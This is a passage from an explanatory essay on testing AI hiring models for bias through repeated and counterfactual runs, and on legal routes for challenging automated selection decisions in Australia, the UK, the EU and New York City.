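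A model's reasons are still worth keeping because a reviewer can check them against the file, as happened with applicant 217. But the comment about applicant 305 does not answer her question, so the reviewer needs an experiment to answer it.

### Rerunning the case and changing one fact at a time

The reviewer starts by checking whether the system still behaves as it did. She runs all 400 applications through it again with the same instructions and text. In these invented figures, the average score was 55.0 during the vacancy and is now 55.2. Chance could easily produce a difference of half a point, so she has no sign of a general change.

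Next, she runs applicant 305's CV 200 times. The scores average 64, with a standard deviation of 4, and reach the pass mark in 13 runs. The logged score of 61 was slightly below average, but bad luck doesn't explain the rejection, since the model rejects this CV more than nine times in ten.

She then changes one fact at a time and runs each new version 200 times:

| Version of the CV | Average score | Runs that reach 70 |
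|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 64.0 | 13 of 200 |
| Same facts, reworded | 64.5 | 17 of 200 |
| A name common in the city | 64.2 | 15 of 200 |
| One more large contract | 66.0 | 32 of 200 |
| Degree from Lyon instead of Lagos | 69.0 | 80 of 200 |

The reworded CV is included for comparison because harmless changes in presentation can alter a model's scores. If rewording had also added five points, the effect of the degree would mean little. Here rewording adds half a point, and the degree raises the score more than another large contract does.

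An average can still hide how often a version passes. A version that scored 50 in half its runs and 78 in the other half would also average 64, but it would pass half the time. The reviewer should therefore compare the full spread of scores. She can check whether chance could explain a difference with a permutation test, which Chauvin and colleagues used to detect changed models. She mixes the 400 scores from the Lagos and Lyon versions, splits them at random into two groups of 200, and records the difference between the averages, repeating this thousands of times. If random splits almost never produce a gap of at least five points, chance is a poor explanation.

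This test needs many runs. With three scores from each version, there are only 20 ways to split the six scores into two groups of three. Even if every Lyon score were higher than every Lagos score, two of the 20 splits would give a gap that large, one in each direction, so the probability could not fall below 10%. The reviewer should also choose the facts to test in advance, because if she tries 20 irrelevant changes, on average one will pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

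Replacing Lagos with Lyon may change more than the country, because the two universities may differ in reputation. Karvonen and Marks had the same difficulty when they used colleges to signal race. They paired Howard with Georgetown and Morehouse with Emory, each pair in the same city and broadly comparable in standing, but accepted that this could not fully isolate race. The reviewer can try several universities from each country. If scores average 68.7 with three little-known French universities and 64.3 with three leading Nigerian ones, the model is probably responding to the country.

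Their results also show why she must use the city's complete instructions and job description. The same models had looked almost unbiased in their simple test. Facts can interact, so a foreign degree might matter only for someone with a career break. Changing one fact at a time would miss this, but testing every combination, as Hoffmann's team did, would reveal it. Five facts with two values each make 32 versions, or 6,400 runs at 200 runs per version.

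Finally, the reviewer tests the whole pool. Of the 60 applicants with degrees from outside Europe, three reached the shortlist (5%), compared with 37 of the other 340 (11%). The groups may differ in experience, so this gap alone proves little. She therefore runs each of the 60 CVs 20 times as submitted and 20 times with a European degree. On average, three pass as submitted and eight with the European degree. She tests the other 340 CVs in the same way, substituting degrees from outside Europe, and their scores fall by about as much as the first group's rose. The results show that the problem affected several people who never complained. The test takes 16,000 runs, which would cost €160 at one cent each.

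The result is less definite for applicant 305 herself. In 100 runs, the model rejects her about 93 times with the Lagos degree and 60 times with the Lyon one, so the degree accounts for roughly a third of her rejections. With the Lyon degree, she would probably still have been rejected, but her chance of passing would have been about six times as high. The experiment also doesn't show whether the penalty was justified. The city might have a good reason to prefer a local qualification for some posts, but only the people who set the criteria can explain that reason.

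A reviewer with a copy of the model can also examine its internal calculations. Karvonen and Marks measured how the numbers inside four open models differed, on average, between texts about Black and White people, and between texts about men and women. While each model processed a résumé, they shifted these numbers to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test. The shift also removed most of the gap when the college was the only hint of an applicant's race, which suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations. Only the supplier could do this with a commercial model.

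If the supplier has retired the model, these tests would measure its successor instead. The city would do better to run them while the vacancy is open and keep the results. Twenty runs for each of the 360 rejected applicants would be 7,200 runs and cost €72 at the same price. The results would later show how close each person had been to passing.

### Human panels rationalise too

A supplier could reply that human panels are no better. Panel members also give reasons after making up their minds and, like the participants in Wilson's experiment, may not know what influenced them. Castleman and colleagues consider human decisions a poor standard for judging models, because people also make biased and mistaken choices. The supplier is right about written reasons, since "Limited evidence of strategic procurement" from a panel member is little better as evidence of what influenced the decision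 than the same words from a model.

A reviewer can ask a panel member why another applicant with equally little experience got through, or whether the chair said anything about foreign degrees. The answers may be wrong, but the reviewer can compare them with notes and colleagues' accounts, and a witness who lies to a court risks punishment. A language model normally keeps no memory of scoring an applicant, so if a leading question gets it to admit to a fault, as may well happen, the admission is no more reliable than a denial.

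A model is easier to test by experiment than a panel member. To match the 400 runs of the Lagos and Lyon versions, a panel member would have to read nearly the same CV 400 times. At ten minutes per reading, this would take about 67 hours, and they would recognise the CV by the second reading. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest showing human recruiters the same invented profiles that they gave the model. Like economists' tests of employers, this can show how recruiters behave on average, but it will rarely show whether a particular panel member marked down a particular applicant.

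It may therefore be easier to show that a model penalised a foreign degree than that a person did, provided the model still exists. A reviewer who suspects that somebody rigged the process for a friend needs witnesses. There are witnesses even when a model is used, because people wrote the instructions, set the pass mark and decided that nobody would read files that scored below 62.

Neither rerunning the model nor questioning the expert fully explains a decision they made together. In applicant 217's case, a rerun would show how the model scores her CV, and the panel member would give his account of why he lowered his grade. The best evidence of what he would have decided without the model is the grade of 74 he entered before he saw its score.

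## How can a candidate or an outside body challenge the result?

Applicant 217's first grade of 74 helps her only if someone with the power to change the result sees it. Apart from claims for damages, there are three main ways this can happen. An independent body can decide again who deserved the post. The law can require the employer to disclose its reasons and the material behind them, so that the candidate can contest them. Or an outside auditor can check the tool for all applicants. None of these reliably identifies a suitable applicant whom a model rejected and who never suspected a mistake.

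### Deciding again: the Services Australia promotions

Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's welfare payments, employs more than 34,000 people and often recruits in bulk. In December 2020 it advertised a range of jobs at two grades and received about 18,000 applications. According to the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022), the agency gave the selection to an outside recruitment firm and tried a new, entirely online process in order to hire faster and use less staff time.

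Candidates completed psychometric tests, questionnaires and self-recorded video answers, and had to reach a benchmark at each step to go on to the next. The process used automated and "AI-assisted" techniques, and no selection panel sifted applications or interviewed anyone. The last step decided who entered a "merit pool", a list from which an agency can fill similar vacancies for 18 months. From August 2021, Services Australia promoted 747 existing public servants from these pools.

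Public servants who missed out on a promotion could ask the Merit Protection Commissioner, an independent official, for a review. A committee of three then compared the promoted person with everyone who had applied for the review, and decided afresh who had the most merit. The agency had to accept the committee's decision. The committee could replace the agency's choice with one it thought better, whereas a court usually considers only whether a decision was lawful.

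The commissioner received 279 applications about the Services Australia promotions and set up 16 committees. The committees reviewed 115 promotions and overturned 11 (9.6%), compared with about 1% in earlier years. In the same year, committees overturned only one of the 154 other promotions they reviewed across the public service. If every promotion had been equally likely to be overturned, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. This figure slightly overstates the certainty, because each committee considered several promotions together.

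The commissioner concluded that the process had not always picked the best candidates. Services Australia reviewed the process and changed its plans for later rounds. The commissioner also advised agencies trying a new automated method to consider running another process alongside it at first, to check that the best candidates are getting through.

### What the eleven reversals leave open

The committees reviewed only 15% of the promotions, and they did not choose them at random. Applying the 9.6% rate to all 747 would give about 71 mistaken promotions, but that may be too high, because staff may have contested the ones that looked weakest. Across all agencies that year, 84% of eligible applications came from people who were not alleging a mistake. They had won a promotion themselves and applied in case a colleague's challenge cost them the job.

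A reversal did not necessarily mean that the original assessment was wrong. Candidates could submit new evidence, and the committee could interview them or call their referees. In a later annual report, the Merit Protection Commissioner (2025) explains that committees judged merit as it stood on the day of their own decision. At least seven months passed between the advertisement and the first promotions, so someone who had done the higher job temporarily in the meantime could win a review even if the online tests had ranked them correctly.

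It is also hard to say how much the AI contributed, because the annual report does not separate the AI-assisted steps from the questionnaires and ordinary tests. The system dates from 2020 and was not a present-day language model. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Merit in the APS* reports that committees overturned 11 of 355 promotions, or 3%, in 2024–25. Nine of the 11 were among the 155 promotions from Services Australia and two were among the 200 from other agencies, although the commissioner had seen no effect from a bulk recruitment round that year. The agency's size, its merit pools or the way its staff use reviews may therefore explain part of the earlier figure.

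The case is still good evidence that a fresh decision can expose a weak process. The committees found the problem just by comparing people, and nobody had to understand the software.

But very few of the 18,000 applicants could ask them to. Only permanent public servants at the fifth grade or below could, if they had applied for a job in the same location and another permanent public servant had won it. An outsider who failed the first online test could not. Eligible staff had 14 days from the official notice of the promotion to ask. The notice named the winner, and colleagues often have some idea of how they compare, so this kind of review is probably more useful for promotions than for outside recruitment.

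The review committees relied on the job description, referees' reports, the selection report and any interview notes. A process without a panel leaves fewer of these records, so a committee has to do more of the assessment itself. This work is slow. Two people handled all the applications, largely by hand, and Services Australia eventually paid for two more positions, extra hours for the committee chairs and a consultant to start on a new computer system. The funding helped, but a reviewer should not have to depend on money from the agency it is reviewing.

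### From comparing people to checking the process

Australia has since replaced this model. For jobs advertised from 1 April 2025, the Merit Protection Commissioner reviews whether the whole selection process was based on merit and no longer compares candidates. The commissioner's *How reviews are conducted* lists what a reviewer looks for, including fair, job-relevant assessment tasks and a selection report that gives evidence for its conclusions. The reviewer may work from the agency's papers alone and cannot accept new evidence from anyone.

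According to the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Regulation of merit in APS recruitment*, a reviewer can consider information that the agency had but did not give to the decision-maker. This rule would help Applicant 217, because the city had the third page of her CV even though the model never received it. A reference she obtained after her rejection would not count.

If a flaw in the process changed the outcome, the commissioner can overturn the promotion under review, but earlier promotions that have already taken effect remain in place. The commissioner can also recommend that the agency stop using the merit pool. An agency head may refuse a recommendation, but the commissioner then reports the refusal to the head of the Public Service Commission.

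The biggest improvement is that the commissioner can now audit a selection process without waiting for a complaint. An auditor could have examined the Services Australia benchmarks for all 18,000 applicants, including the outsiders. But each test might look relevant to the job, and the report might be complete, even though the tests ranked the wrong people first. The old committees found such errors by reaching a different answer. An auditor who reads only documents may miss them unless they also reassess some of the candidates.

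There is little experience of such challenges so far. The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Find out if a promotion decision and selection exercise has been reviewed* showed two finished reviews by May 2026, both of which let the promotions proceed. It also showed one audit under way at the Department of Home Affairs. The commissioner's office received 34 applications for promotion reviews between July and September 2026.

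Candidates for more senior posts have less protection. Staff at the two executive grades cannot use the new scheme. Under the earlier rules, they could complain only of "serious defects", meaning faults serious enough that the agency would have to rerun the whole selection. The Merit Protection Commissioner's *'Serious defects' in recruitment* describes three complaints that failed this test. In one, applicants for both grades had to answer only the questions for the higher grade. A complaint that a model had misread one applicant's CV would probably have failed too.

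### Finding out what counted against you: the Thomas case

A candidate can't contest material that nobody has told them about. Katie Thomas, a district judge, had this difficulty when she applied in 2021 to become a circuit judge, although no software was involved. She took the Judicial Appointments Commission to court, and the facts here come from the Court of Appeal's *Katie Thomas, R (on the application of) v Judicial Appointments Commission* (2025).

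The Judicial Appointments Commission told candidates that it would consult one senior judge about them, but not that this judge would ask many others. Some of those judges made negative comments about Thomas. The interviewing panel saw the comments, discussed the subject with her without mentioning them, and graded her C, or sufficient, for working and communicating with others. In March 2022 the commission's selection committee lowered the grade to D. The commission selected 29 people for 45 posts in criminal work, and Thomas would have been one of them if she had kept her original grade.

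Part of the disagreement was about Thomas's decision to introduce distancing at her court shortly before the first pandemic lockdown. She did so because a coroner had warned her in confidence of what was coming. The courts service told her to reverse the changes, and she refused. The panel called the episode "a strong example" of her ability. A commissioner on the committee thought it showed the opposite, because Thomas had acted without authority and had not tried to persuade anyone. The commissioner later said that evidence from the selection day had mattered more than the comments.

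Thomas learned none of this from her feedback. The first letter quoted the panel's view that she was selectable and said that other candidates had been stronger. The second also quoted the panel's praise, including the "strong example", but said that she was "not presently selectable". She replied that "some 'other thing' was factored in at the final stage" and asked what it was. She suspected that a bullying complaint she had made against another judge had counted against her. It had not, but she learned this only after the Court of Appeal allowed her claim to proceed in June 2024, more than two years after her rejection.

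Both letters gave her reasons from people who had not made the final decision. An employer could easily do the same with a model by sending a candidate the panel's comments when the model's score had determined the result.

Although the commission could lawfully use such comments, its practice was to ask for consent to show them to a candidate only in exceptional circumstances, and the court held that this unlawfully fettered its discretion. In each case it must choose between at least five options:

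- disregard the comments
- explore them at interview without mentioning them
- tell the candidate the gist
- ask the source for consent to disclose them
- disclose them even if the source refuses

The commission must also tell candidates in advance what kinds of people it may ask about them.

Thomas won declarations to this effect. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal hands down ruling on secret soundings in judicial appointments* reports that the GMB trade union, which supported her claim, called the ruling a victory against "the old boys' network". But she did not get the job, and the judges would not quash the decision. They could not say whether the commission had used the comments fairly in her case, because they had not seen them. Her lawyers had asked for the comments only at the hearing, which was far too late, so the practical lesson for candidates is to ask for the record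 early.

The judgment does not discuss software, but its reasoning easily extends to a public body that uses a model. If candidates should know what kinds of people may comment on them, they should also know that a model will. The argument for showing them the comment is stronger than it was for Thomas, because confidentiality protects judges who might otherwise be afraid to speak frankly about a colleague, and that reason does not apply to a model. If the city had sent applicant 217 the comment "No evidence of budget responsibility" before it made its decision, she could have pointed to page three the same day.

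This route is expensive and limited in scope. Thomas's case lasted more than three years from the rejection letter to the judgment, and private employers do not owe applicants the same public-law duty of fairness.

### European rights to an explanation

In the EU, a candidate can start without going to court, by using their right under the GDPR to ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data. The organisation must normally provide it free of charge and within a month. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, so a model's score and comments about an applicant almost certainly are too. If the decision was solely automated, the candidate can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

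The court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer a poor risk. The agency resisted explaining how it had reached that result, citing trade secrecy.

The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the data. A description of every step would not be enough, and neither would a complicated formula, which most people could not understand. The court suggested that an organisation might instead tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against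 the person's and decides how much the person may see.

An explanation of this kind would suit applicant 305, whose rejection was automated because nobody read her file. "Limited evidence of strategic procurement" gives her nothing to contest. She would know what to contest if the city told her that her CV reached the pass mark in 13 of 200 test runs, and in 80 when her degree was changed from Lagos to Lyon. The city can give her these figures only if someone ran the test while the model was still available.

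Applicant 217's case is different because a panel member read her CV and entered his own grade, so the city could say that a person made the decision. She could still get a copy of the score and the comment, but perhaps not an explanation of how the model had worked. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is meant for such cases, where an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person decides. It gives anyone seriously affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

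A useful answer to the candidate would state that the model received two of her three pages and scored her at 68, and that the panel member had given her 74 before he saw the model's score. A poor answer would state only that AI supported the assessment and that she did not meet the third criterion. Both answers describe a role for the system, and regulators and courts will have to decide whether the second is "meaningful".

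The article also requires the person to consider that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, so a candidate who was merely unlucky may struggle to use it. It does not apply where EU law already provides the same right. It depends on the postponed high-risk rules, so candidates probably cannot rely on it before December 2027. Even then, an explanation does not change the result, and the candidate still has to persuade the employer, a regulator or a court to act on it.

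### New York City's bias audits

An explanation of one candidate's result doesn't show how a tool treats whole groups, so New York City requires an audit of the group results. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) explains that an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. An independent auditor does the calculations, but the employer or its supplier arranges the audit. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

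The auditor first works out a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. The rule text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* requires both figures for each category. The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. These invented results for 1,400 applicants, simplified to four groups, show why the combinations matter:

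| Group | Applicants | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 100 | 20% | 0.91 |
| White women | 500 | 110 | 22% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 44 | 22% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 26 | 13% | 0.59 |

Women pass at 19.4% and men at 20.6%, a ratio of 0.94. Black applicants pass at 17.5% and White applicants at 21%, a ratio of 0.83. Both ratios are above the traditional warning threshold of 0.8, yet Black women pass at little more than half the rate of the groups with the highest pass rates.

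The city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish the ratio of 0.59 and keep using the tool, although anyone who wanted to sue for discrimination could use the figure as evidence.

When a tool scores applicants without selecting anybody, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for all applicants. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, this count can miss a gap in who gets interviewed, because two groups could have equal shares above the median while one of them hardly appears in the top tenth.

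The auditor may also leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could be 99 people in a pool of 5,000. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023) notes that the published summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio. Missing data is harder to make up for, because an auditor cannot include people whose group is unknown. Many employers do not record applicants' race and gender, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

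The main limitation of an impact ratio is that it measures equality between groups, not accuracy. A tool that shortlisted 40 of 400 applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in the long run, but on average it would find only two of the 20 suitable people. The audit would not cover disability or age, which is the subject of the main claims against Workday. It would detect the lower scores for foreign degrees only if they affected one racial or ethnic group more than another. The audit covers the past year's results, and a supplier may have changed the model several times since.

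### When the auditor's auditor finds little enforcement

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the New York law applies. PYMNTS reports that the original proposal covered most automated hiring tools, but the final version covers only those that substantially assist or replace human decision-making. Some employers say their tools do neither. Employers commonly say that a person makes the final decision, which can therefore help them avoid the audit even if that person sees only the applicants the tool has passed. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the rule covers tools that screen applicants at an early stage.

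DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who found enforcement of the law ineffective in December 2025, criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance checks. A software supplier's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

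The department had received two complaints about such tools in two years, but this is no evidence that employers were complying with the law. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, only three reached the right place. Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because one of the main breaches of the law is failing to tell candidates about a tool, and candidates who have not been told have no reason to complain.

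According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more checks that don't depend on a complaint. A city with the power to look for unreported tools could at least find employers that have never published an audit, which an explanation given to a candidate would not reveal.

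### The rejection nobody questions

The routes differ most in who has to notice that something is wrong:

| Route | Who can start it | Records it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh decision (Australia's old model) | Certain colleagues of the person promoted | The applications, referees' reports and selection report, plus new evidence | Outsiders, and anyone who does not apply for a review |
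| Process review (Australia's new model) | Certain public servants, or the commissioner without a complaint | Everything the agency knew at the time | A well-documented process that ranks people wrongly |
| Disclosure and reasons | The candidate | The score, the comment, what the model received and who saw its output | Group patterns, and anyone who does not ask |
| Bias audit (New York City) | The employer must arrange it; the city can check | Results by sex and by race or ethnicity | Errors that affect all groups equally |

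In the example of 400 applicants, the model wrongly rejects three suitable people. Suppose that one rejected applicant in ten asks for an explanation, and that half of the wrongly rejected applicants who ask can recognise the mistake from the explanation. Each of the three then has a 5% chance of discovering the mistake, and the chance that at least one does is about 14%. A bias audit would not reveal the mistakes if the three came from different groups. Australia's commissioner could look for them without a complaint, but would have to read a large part of the rejected applications to find them.

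An employer could improve these odds by sending every rejected applicant the model's comment without being asked. If half of the wrongly rejected people still recognise the mistake and reply, the chance that at least one does so rises to 88%. A panel checking files at random would have to read 180 of the 360 rejected files to have the same chance of finding a mistake. At ten minutes per file, that would take 30 hours. If a fifth of the rejected applicants challenged their results, with or without good reason, the panel would have 72 files to read, which would take 12 hours.

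The applicants can check for errors without pay, and they know their own careers better than any panel does. Some would learn which phrases the model rewards and use them next time, and a few would argue at length over a fair result. These are real drawbacks, but probably smaller than losing the best candidate. But applicant 217 would benefit far more than applicant 305, whose comment contains no error she could point to. Someone else would have to test whether the model marks down foreign degrees, and none of these routes requires anyone to do so.
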